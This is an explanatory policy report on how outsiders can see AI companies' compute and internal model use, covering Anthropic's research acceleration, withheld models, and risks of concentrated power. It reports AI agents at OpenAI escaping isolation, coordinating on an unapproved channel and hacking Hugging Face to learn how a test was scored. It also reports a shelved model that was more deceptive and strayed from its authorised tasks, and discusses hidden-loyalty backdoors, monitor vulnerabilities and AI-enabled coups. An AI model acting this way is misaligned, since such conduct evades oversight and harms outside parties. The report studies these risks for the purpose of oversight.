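| Proposed EIA survey | Known to the EIA but not published | Undecided | Undecided |
| US utilities' sales reports | No | No | "Data centre" only |
| Texas law on large users | Known to the utility | No | No |
| New York moratorium | No reporting duty | No reporting duty | No reporting duty |
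| Air permit for turbines | Yes, often a subsidiary | No | No |

### What electricity records can show about AI use

A site's electricity records can show how large it is and when it started running. The power supply also limits how many chips can run there, so a company can't secretly run a gigawatt of AI chips on a 100-megawatt connection. If a site's consumption doubles in three months, the operator has probably switched on a lot of new equipment.

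Annual totals show little about when a data centre uses electricity. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts for six months and then shuts down uses 438 gigawatt-hours, as much as one that draws 50 megawatts all year. More frequent readings would tell the two apart. The IEA reports that the load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, so very detailed readings might also distinguish them from ordinary data centres. But both training and everyday use of models cause such swings, and utilities don't normally publish a customer's readings.

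Utilities' sales reports also leave out electricity that a data centre generates for itself. If xAI ran Colossus 2 entirely on its own turbines, the local utility could truthfully report selling the site no electricity. Investigators would have to look at air permits, gas deliveries or aerial photographs instead.

Electricity records do not show whose model is running. Anthropic began renting capacity at Colossus 1 in 2026, and a meter there would have recorded the same number of megawatts whether the chips ran its Claude models or xAI's Grok. In a Google data centre, one grid connection may supply Google's researchers, its advertising systems and several cloud customers.

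It is even harder to see what the computing is used for. According to Bot Mutiny, xAI told an appeals court that the US military relies on Grok for targeting. The company disclosed this while trying to pause the lawsuit over its turbines. Data on the turbines' fuel consumption could not have shown it.

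## What do AI companies run internally, and who can see it?

Power records don't show what the chips are computing, so outsiders learn about AI companies' internal work mainly from the companies themselves. Much of this information concerns Anthropic, which published figures about its own research in 2026 and then had to describe its business to investors.

### What the models do

AI companies do research in a repeating cycle. A researcher thinks of a possible improvement, writes code to test it, runs the test on chips, studies the results and decides what to try next. AI models now help with every step. Charnock and colleagues write that models also generate training data, and cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex models.

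This work requires chips to run both the model and the experiments it starts. An engineer who supervises several AI agents can also start many more experiments than one who writes all the code by hand.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI. If this went far enough, a model could design and build its successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and might never reach it. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan. By his account, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement.

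### How much of Anthropic's work does Claude do?

Anthropic reported in its securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company added in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). In the third quarter, each engineer added over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly tell Claude what to write, then review the result.

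Code is easy to count, but more code does not necessarily mean more progress. A model can write a thousand lines where a good engineer would have written a hundred, or make many small tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. When Anthropic reported an eightfold increase earlier, it said that this almost certainly overstated the real gain, according to the website Tokenfeed. In a survey, 130 employees estimated that they got about four times as much done with AI, which the company also thought was somewhat too high.

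Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

This is closer to what outsiders want to know, but harder to measure. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and they may give Claude too much credit or too little. The result also depends on what counts as leading. If a researcher chooses the question and checks the answer while Claude does everything in between, either could count as the leader. Without similar figures from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, it is hard to tell whether Anthropic is unusual.

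In an internal test of research judgement, Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. People are more likely to choose badly at difficult moments, so Claude might do less well against them on ordinary decisions.

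### Does internal use make research faster?

In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed. The statement comes from the company's latest risk report, as covered in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, then examined the question from inside Anthropic and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI.

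Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. He argues that researchers with no chips can't test their ideas, and that chips are no use to a company with no ideas to test. He uses a simple model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

"Labour" here includes both human and AI work. If AI quadruples labour while compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.1. This helps explain how employees could feel four times as productive while the company's research went only about twice as fast.

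But Anthropic's compute grew. The company spent 3.8 times as much on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 as it did a year earlier, when it spent $2.334 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If research compute grew at the same rate, the increase would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast without any extra labour, which is most of the doubling that METR found. If research compute only doubled, it would have made progress about 1.4 times as fast.

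The lower figure may be closer to the truth, because Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold over the same period, and serving customers must have taken up a good part of the new chips. Tadepalli concludes that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. But the two causes are hard to separate, because a company whose AI produces more ideas worth testing has reason to buy more chips to test them.

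### How companies divide their compute

Dylan Patel estimates that a leading AI company has so far used about 50% of its compute for research, 10% for developing models and 40% for serving customers. Research means testing new designs, training data and settings, while development means training the model the company intends to use or sell.

Developing a model takes so little of a company's computing capacity because engineers struggle to use all their chips on one model at the same time. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel said that the main stage of training Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. That is at most about 33 megawatt-years (a megawatt-year is one megawatt running for a year). A company that runs two gigawatts all year uses 2,000 megawatt-years, so this stage would take less than 2% of its capacity for the year. Later training stages and abandoned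 attempts would add to that.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that serving customers took a smaller share, perhaps 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Part of the difference comes from what each figure includes. Patel counts the chips Amazon uses to run Claude for its own cloud customers as Anthropic's, but Anthropic's compute bill may not include their cost.

Patel expects the share that serves customers to shrink, and says it had already begun to do so by August. His evidence was that Anthropic kept adding compute every month while its revenue growth levelled off, so more of the new chips must have been going to research. The quarterly figures published since then allow a rough check:

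| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72 cents |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents |
| Third | $16.8 billion | almost $10 billion | almost 60 cents |

The first two rows follow from prospectus figures reported by EconoTimes and Parekh. Parekh also gives the third-quarter revenue, and that quarter's compute spending comes from Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

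In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent about 15 cents on serving customers for every dollar of revenue. If that ratio held through the third quarter, serving customers took about 20% of compute spending in the first quarter, 31% in the second and 25% in the third. This fits Patel's account, but compute prices could also explain much of the change. Anthropic's short-term contracts in the third quarter were expensive, so its compute spending probably grew faster than its computing power.

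### Will customers or researchers get the new chips?

Patel calls his forecast "very non-consensus". Most people expect companies to eventually use most of their compute to serve customers, because a company trains a model once and may then run it for hundreds of millions of users, who also pay for the chips.

Patel thinks that the rising value of a megawatt will have the opposite effect. If a company earns $35 million a year from each megawatt that serves customers, and a better model raises this to $70 million, it could pay its bills with half as many megawatts and give the rest to its researchers. He believes the executives and boards of Anthropic and OpenAI would choose this over paying dividends, because they expect a more capable model to be worth far more later.

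Shareholders might object if a company kept more of its compute for internal use. Dwarkesh Patel imagined a company with 20 gigawatts that moves 10% of its compute from customers to training. At $100 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt, it would give up $200 billion a year. Anthropic's founders can outvote its public shareholders on most matters, but the company still needs sales to meet its cloud commitments.

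Some of the disagreement is about what "inference" means. People often use it to mean serving customers, but modern training also involves a great deal of inference. In reinforcement learning, the company runs the model many times on the same kind of task, and the training process rewards the better attempts. Patel expects this kind of work to take most of the compute. Inference could therefore take up most of a company's chips even if serving customers used only a minority of them.

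None of these figures separates the chips that run models for a company's own staff from those used for experiments. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a reporting system with a separate category for "internal inference", which would show the difference.

### Stronger models that the public can't use

In November 2026 Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than the ones they sold. According to Axios, the models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed that their companies could release them safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The companies have not published enough about these models for outsiders to check how much more powerful they are.

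A smaller gap is normal in the industry. A company has to finish and test a model before selling it, and its staff can use it in the meantime. Anthropic has said that its employees widely used Mythos late in its development. It also published detailed test results for the model before releasing it, so outsiders knew that it existed and was much better at hacking than earlier models.

Safety concerns can lengthen the gap. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later version,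 GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

A company can also hold back a model because its own researchers benefit more from it than customers would. Patel thinks both reasons could lead Anthropic to keep its best model in-house for six months. If AI doubled the pace of research, a six-month lead would be worth as much as a one-year lead at the old pace.

Both motives look the same from outside, because either way the company has a strong model that nobody else can use. The company's own staff would see a difference, since a company that considers a model dangerous should limit its use internally too, whereas one that mainly wants an advantage should use it as widely as possible. In August Patel said that OpenAI had not deployed its newest Astra model widely even among its own staff, which suggests caution in that case. Axios reports that employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models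 for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold back.

The line between internal and public access is not always clear. Patel complains that the version of Mythos Anthropic sells won't help him make AI models run more efficiently, although Anthropic has an obvious use for that skill. He also says that Jane Street, a trading firm, has an exclusive contract for an "Ultrafast" mode of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI also uses this mode internally.

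### Why internal use leaves fewer traces

A model used only internally doesn't get the scrutiny that outside users, testers and journalists give a released one. It also has no published price from which outsiders could roughly estimate what it costs to run, and employees who see it fail are usually required to keep that confidential.

An internal model brings in no revenue, so a company can include the cost of running it in a much larger total for research and development. The company could double its spending on internal use and cut spending on experiments by the same amount without changing that total.

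The companies also have reasons to say little. Charnock and colleagues point out that how a company divides its compute could reveal a new training run to competitors long before the model appears. If a company announced that it was moving chips from customers to internal research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same. Details of how a company monitors its AI agents could also help people, or the agents themselves, evade the monitoring.

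### What companies choose to show

Some companies have started to publish a technical measure of their progress. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released a chart of the company's "pretraining loss" going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded with the same chart for his company. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that AI companies rarely share this kind of data.

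Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, so it falls as models improve. It is often easier to read as "perplexity":

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. The charts allow comparisons over several years, but perplexity doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. The charts also don't show outsiders how much a company uses a model or what for.

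AI companies sometimes give outsiders access to their internal systems. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers have examined unreleased versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards and found ways around them. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

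AI companies usually decide what the evaluators they invite can publish. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's study of its research speed. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers go faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on information it had to leave out. But much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so Tadepalli and other critics have to argue about the 80% without seeing much of what METR based it on.

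### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

An incident at OpenAI gave outsiders an unusually detailed view of internal AI use. In July 2026 the company was testing how well AI agents can attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test, rather than to steal the answers.

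Hugging Face could look for signs of the break-in on its own machines, but it could not have counted the agents inside OpenAI or read their reasoning without access to OpenAI's records. METR's account is valuable because it covers the agents' motive as well as the damage. Agents that break into another company to learn how a test works require different safeguards than agents that are only trying to cheat on it.

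The incident also shows that AI agents used only inside a company can still harm people outside it. These agents were taking a test and no customers were using them, yet they harmed another company.

The public probably heard about this case because the agents attacked somebody else. If they had broken only into OpenAI's own systems, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI to report it, by choice or because a law required it. Known incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often internal agents misbehave.

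Lawsuits may reveal more about what AI companies run internally. They have already revealed OpenAI's planned compute spending and the size of XTX's order from Dell. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

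### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Outside evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information.

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. In the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

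Both sides could be partly right, because a researcher can have permission to work with an evaluator and still share something the rules forbid. An outsider would need to see the messages and the rules to judge the case, but OpenAI has good reasons not to publish messages about sensitive information.

The dismissals could make other employees more cautious, whichever side is right. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the firings had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. Employees who don't know which conversations with METR could get them fired may answer only the questions they are asked, so METR might not learn of problems it doesn't already know to ask about.

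## Could hidden compute give a few people unchecked power?

Employees who can refuse an instruction or talk to an outsider are one of the checks on what an AI company does with its models. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues argue that a company's internal use of AI could weaken this check and most of the others. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, was a co-author. Their argument has five premises:

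1. A company uses AI to speed up its own AI research.
2. The better models that result speed up the research further, so the company pulls ahead of its rivals.
3. Nobody outside the company can see this happening.
4. The lead makes the company extremely rich and gives it abilities that only states used to have, such as advanced cyberweapons.
5. Rivals, suppliers, employees and governments can't restrain the company in time.

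The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be about 17% (0.7^5). So the risk can be serious even if the conclusion is far from certain.

### From faster research to political power

Stix and colleagues illustrate the speed-up with a calculation. They start from an estimate that better algorithms make AI training three times as efficient every year, so the same result needs only a third of the compute. They then suppose that a company's own AI raises this to nine times a year. The time t, in years, that the company needs for what used to be a year's progress is:

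9^t = 3, so t = 0.5

An increase in efficiency growth from threefold to ninefold a year doubles the speed of progress, since a year's progress now takes six months. Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but at three times the speed, efficiency would grow 27-fold a year and the same progress would take four months. METR found close to a doubling at Anthropic, though extra chips explain part of it.

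Outsiders have followed AI progress partly by watching for new chips and data centres. The gains in this example all come from better software, so a company could make them on chips it already has, and the public might get no warning.

A company with very capable AI workers could run as many copies as its chips allow and use them to compete in almost any industry. Regulators might need months to understand decisions the company makes in hours. Unions would have little influence over a company that employs few people.

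This economic strength could turn into political power without anyone planning it. A government might come to depend on the company's models for military planning or policy advice, giving the company great influence that nobody voted for. A small group could also seize power on purpose. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to a new model. They could use it to write propaganda, find people's psychological weaknesses and plan complicated schemes, work that normally takes many people and leaves a paper trail.

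### Why seizing power takes many people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines deliberate seizures of power. An illegal takeover of a country requires soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. They can refuse or warn others, which helps protect democracies. If AI could do their jobs, a very small group could seize power without their cooperation. A head of government might openly replace them with AI systems that obey only one person.

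The leaders of an AI company could gain power in two other ways. One is exclusive access, where a few people use a model that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

The other route is a hidden loyalty, where a developer trains a model to serve one person's interests while behaving normally in every test. Other organisations, perhaps including the army, then adopt the model. Stix and colleagues add that an employee could tamper with the training process so that later models inherit the same loyalty.

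There has already been a crude attempt to bias a model in favour of its owner. Stix and colleagues cite a report that xAI's Grok 3 had instructions to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation", and an xAI engineer seemed to confirm this. The instruction was a line of plain text in a public model. A preference trained into a model would be much harder to find, and the public couldn't test for it if only the company used the model.

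Exclusive access requires a large lead, and probably a lot of compute. A hidden loyalty can work in a model that is only as good as its competitors, as long as important organisations use it. Counting chips can therefore help outsiders judge which companies might get far ahead, but not whether a model has a hidden loyalty.

Both routes also require AI that reliably does what the group wants. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face though no one at the company intended it, and Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly found their strongest models hard to control. Anyone who relied on such models for a coup would be taking a huge risk. But the companies are working hard to make their models more obedient, and if they succeed, the models would also be more dependable for someone planning a coup.

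### Would the lead last?

A company pulls ahead only if its research speeds up more than its rivals' research does. If it works at speed a and its closest rival at speed b, then after T months its lead is:

lead = T × (a ÷ b − 1)

A company's lead is the number of months its rival would need to reach the company's current position. If the company works at twice the normal speed for a year and the rival doesn't speed up, the company ends the year 12 months ahead. If AI lets the rival work at 1.8 times the normal speed, the lead is about 1.3 months.

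Anthropic's main rivals also want AI to do their research. Kwon and Casper report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. To gain a large lead, one company would have to get much more out of such systems than the others, or have them much earlier.

A head start in AI has not always brought power. By one employee's account, Anthropic had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic did not release its model then, and OpenAI became the best-known AI company. But the models of 2022 could do little to help build their successors, so a six-month head start mattered less then than it might now.

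Chinese developers offer the best evidence that a company can stay close to the leaders with much less compute. Chinese companies together own only about 5% of the world's AI compute, yet DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. According to a 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, the number of developers with a model that offers the best performance at its price rose from two to eight in three years, and they include Chinese companies. A model usually holds that position for only a few months before a better or cheaper one replaces it.

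But a model can enter this group by being cheap, even if it is well behind the best. The OECD's measure also covers only models that customers can buy, so it wouldn't show a company's lead with an unreleased model.

Rivals also catch up partly by studying released models and training their own on those models' answers. A company that stopped releasing its best models would make this much harder. Stix and colleagues expect companies to withhold their best models for this reason if they believe that whoever first builds AI as capable as people will win the whole market.

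The evidence so far suggests that leads are short when companies sell their best models. There is much less evidence about how long a lead would last if a company kept its best models to itself for a year or more.

### Who would notice?

A company can't easily hide a large data centre. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests that inspectors could use satellite images, supply-chain records and studies of power infrastructure to look for hidden chips.

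A company could still hide a change in how it uses a known data centre, because satellite images would show the same buildings before and after. If OpenAI had moved a tenth of its compute from customers to internal research at the end of 2025, it would have gained about 174,000 H100-equivalents for research, more than four fifths of Anthropic's fleet a year earlier.

Greenblatt's formula for research progress implies that a company could speed up its research a great deal without new chips. With the same compute, ten times as much labour would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it about 12.6 times as fast. But AI workers also need chips, which leaves fewer for experiments. A sudden, hidden acceleration is therefore plausible mainly at companies that already have very large fleets of chips. Outsiders can identify those companies, but they can't see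 how the chips are being used.

Rivals can sometimes learn more about an AI company than the public can. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law and can order companies to hand over information, examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that the cloud companies could get confidential details of their partners' models, finances and customers. Some deals may also let the companies place engineers inside each other's businesses.

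Google or Amazon might therefore notice if Anthropic's research suddenly sped up. But they would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, since they own shares in Anthropic and could use what they learned for their own models. Voters and most governments could still be unaware of a lead that two or three large companies know about.

### Who could stop the company?

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, so the owners of the chips could in principle shut the two companies down. Cloud companies sometimes cut off customers. For example, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, a few days after the attack on the US Capitol.

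Cutting off Anthropic would be much harder. It rents computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so a single supplier could hurt the company badly but not stop it. Each supplier would lose a customer that has promised it tens of billions of dollars, and Amazon and Google would also reduce the value of their own shares in Anthropic. The suppliers would also have to know that something was wrong before they could act to protect the public.

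The threat of a cut-off also doesn't apply to every AI developer. Google DeepMind runs on its parent company's chips, and SpaceX and Meta own large numbers of chips. If the leaders of one of these companies wanted to misuse a powerful model, no outside cloud company could stop them by cutting off their computing power.

Governments have stronger tools. They can restrict chip exports, as the United States has done with China, refuse permits, or take a company to court. But they may hesitate to use these powers against a company they depend on. xAI has told a court that the US military relies on Grok for targeting, which would make it hard to shut Grok down quickly.

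AI companies can also try to influence the politicians who might restrain them. *The Closing Window* predicts that they will lobby against limits on AI development and perhaps use their own models to sway public opinion. It cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site aimed at discrediting critics.

None of this shows that every check would fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that anyone who predicts that concentrated power will lead to catastrophe must explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. Stix and colleagues explain well why regulators might be too slow, but say much less about large suppliers, rival companies and courts. The claim that nobody could restrain the company is the weakest part of the argument today. It would be stronger if companies owned more of their chips, needed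 fewer employees and sold more services to governments.

### How control of chips could shut out rivals

A company can also gain power over others by controlling something they need, even without a research breakthrough. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) warns that whoever controls access to computing power can decide "whose models compete" and which startups grow. The owner of the chips could refuse to sell to a competitor, charge it more or give its own models priority. Customers who had built their products around one cloud would find it expensive to leave. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, includes one comment warning that established companies could use control of compute and exclusive supply deals "to squeeze new labs".

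If Anthropic outbids a startup for chips, the startup may fail, but this is normally just competition. OECD work on AI infrastructure suggests authorities may need to step in when an agreement contains terms, such as exclusivity, that could keep rivals from getting compute or reaching customers.

The evidence on competition is mixed. The OECD's policy brief counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Adjusted for quality, the price of using such models fell by nearly 80% over the same period. Yet almost all of these developers depend on a few suppliers. In 2023, three companies had 74% of the world cloud market, and Nvidia had 90% of the GPU market.

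FTC staff warned that the deals between cloud companies and AI developers could make the cloud companies less willing to supply other developers. The deals also required developers to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud, which could make it harder to switch providers. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Two commissioners dissented from part of the decision to release the findings (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

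The companies sent the FTC their information by September 2024, and the market has changed since. Anthropic now buys compute from several competing suppliers, which makes the fear of control by one cloud company look less serious. The long contracts may still leave less compute for everyone else.

Newer investigations mostly concern chip suppliers, especially Nvidia. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face would tie developers to its chips. It adds that the FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, which designs processors that other companies need and competes with them in data-centre chips. The Justice Department has been looking into Nvidia's wider business for years, according to *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026). France's inquiry into Nvidia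 was almost complete in July, according to *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Portugal's competition authority has also pointed to CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia's chips. It warned that systems like this can lock customers in, according to MLex's *Nvidia's position in AI stack catches Portuguese authority's eye* (2026).

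Companies can sometimes avoid a merger review. The EU normally reviews a purchase only if at least two of the companies involved each have more than €250 million of sales in the EU. Hugging Face, with about $150 million of revenue worldwide, falls below that threshold. In the United States, Nvidia licensed technology from the chip company Groq and hired its founder instead of buying the company. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department is examining whether Nvidia chose this arrangement to avoid a review. A contract to rent chips, however large, isn't normally a merger.

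The EU has gone furthest with cloud companies. Its Digital Markets Act sets special rules for "gatekeepers", companies whose services many businesses need to reach their customers. In December 2026 the EU named Amazon and Microsoft as the first gatekeepers for cloud computing. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* says the two have led the market for nearly twenty years, their technology makes it hard to switch, and their large investments in AI strengthen this position. They have six months to comply. Neither met the law's usual thresholds for users and revenue, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026), so the Commission can act against a powerful company even if it doesn't meet those thresholds.

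These cases could make chips cheaper and help customers change suppliers. They wouldn't limit how much compute Anthropic or OpenAI can use, and cheaper chips could help both companies grow. They also don't require anyone to disclose what the chips are used for.

A developer could also shut out competitors by controlling access to its models. The OECD warns that if only some companies can use the most capable models, large firms in cloud computing, cybersecurity or finance could gain an advantage. Jane Street reportedly already has an exclusive contract for a faster version of one of OpenAI's models. A bank or drug company with plenty of chips but no access to the best model might still fall behind a competitor that has access.

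### Can secrecy make the public safer?

AI companies have a good reason to keep some things secret. A foreign government or criminal group that stole a dangerous model could run it without the developer's safeguards. Stix and colleagues report that 20 companies have promised to protect unreleased models from hackers and from their own employees.

A company can reduce the risk of a model being stolen by letting fewer people use it. But if only top executives have access, hardly anyone is left to notice when they misuse it. The best protection against theft may therefore give a few people the kind of exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors fear.

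Companies can avoid much of this conflict by choosing which facts to keep secret. A company can protect the weights a thief would need to steal its model, and the training methods a rival would want, and still tell a government that the model exists, how well it did in tests of dangerous capabilities and how many people can use it. The choice is harder when the same information is useful to both the public and rivals. The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's study, for example, might have helped both.

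### Is the danger concentration or secrecy?

A few companies could have most of the world's AI compute and disclose how they use it, or a hundred small companies could each keep their work secret. The table compares the main dangers in each case.

| | Outsiders know how companies use their compute | Outsiders don't know |
|---|---|---|
| **A few companies have most of it** | People can see the problem but may have no alternative supplier and no way to force a change | One company could gain a decisive lead before anyone reacts |
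| **Many companies have similar amounts** | No company dominates, but any of them could misuse a dangerous model | No company dominates, but misuse and accidents are hard to trace |

Suppose a company needs 12 months to turn a research lead into power that nobody can take back, and a government needs nine months to stop it. If the government knows from the start, it has three months to spare, but if it finds out after six months, it is three months too late. The company has the same compute in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes from secrecy.

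If five companies have equally good models, none of them has a lead to turn into lasting power, so the six-month delay matters much less for this danger. But the government then has to watch five companies that could each release something harmful.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on human rights in the EU, argues that concentrated power does the most harm when people can't understand a decision, negotiate its terms, switch to another provider or have someone review it. Publishing more information can help people understand a decision, but it doesn't give them another provider to switch to.

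In 2024 Chatham House, a British think tank, published an essay calling for more open-source AI to prevent a few companies from controlling the technology. When a developer publishes its model's weights, other people can study the model and run it themselves. They still need chips, so the largest chip owners keep much of their advantage. Publishing the weights of a model that is good at hacking would also give criminals access to that model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe.

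Disclosure matters most when a few companies are well ahead, because it gives others time to act. But it would do little good if nobody had the legal power or political will to use that time.

### An AI company and a trading firm compared

The argument applies differently to Anthropic and Jane Street, though both have a lot of money and publish little about what they use their chips for.

| Premise | Anthropic | Jane Street |
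|---|---|---|
| It uses AI to speed up its own AI research | Yes, though by how much is in dispute | Perhaps, but its main models predict prices |
| Its lead keeps growing | Not shown, since rivals are speeding up too | Unlikely, since larger trades earn less |
| Outsiders can't see the lead | Partly true | Mostly true |
| The lead brings wealth and state-like abilities | Wealth, and models that are good at hacking | Wealth only, as far as anyone knows |
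| Nobody could restrain it | False today | False today |

Anthropic is the more worrying of the two because of its wealth and its models' abilities. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can also give internal models much more sensitive data than they would give customers, such as detailed records of how users behave, which could show a company what holds people's attention or changes their minds. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has used its models to gain political power, and it depends on suppliers, customers and lenders who could all cause it serious trouble.

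Its founders' voting control weakens one check, so it matters a lot whether the trust that chooses most of the board would learn about a problem inside the company and act on it.

Jane Street is more secretive. It isn't listed on a stock exchange, and it has no reason to let the public test its trading models. But trading profits don't let the firm command soldiers or officials. It could lobby, but it would compete for influence with banks, rival traders and everyone else who lobbies.

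Jane Street's trades also leave records with exchanges, so regulators can investigate the firm without seeing its models or knowing how many GPUs it has. In July 2025 India's markets regulator barred it from trading there, alleging that it had manipulated a share index. The firm denied this, and it regained access within weeks after depositing more than $500 million.

This would change if Jane Street built general-purpose AI, as High-Flyer did, but kept it for its own use. Jane Street could then have a powerful model without any AI customers who might complain about it or public shareholders who might ask what it was for.

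## What must firms report under AI laws, and whom do the laws miss?

If a trading firm built a general-purpose model for its own use, AI laws in three American states and the European Union might require it to tell a regulator, depending mainly on how much computing power the firm used to train the model. California's law and the EU's already apply. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages starting that month.

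Legislators wrote the state laws mainly to prevent disasters, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon. None of the four laws requires a company to report how many AI chips it controls or how it divides them between customers and its own staff.

### California's quarterly summaries

California's Senate Bill 53, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), decides who must report through a chain of definitions:

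1. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks.
2. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.
3. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to.
4. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year, together with its affiliates (companies under the same control).

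The legal term "frontier developer" is narrower than the everyday one because a company can train one of the world's most capable models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

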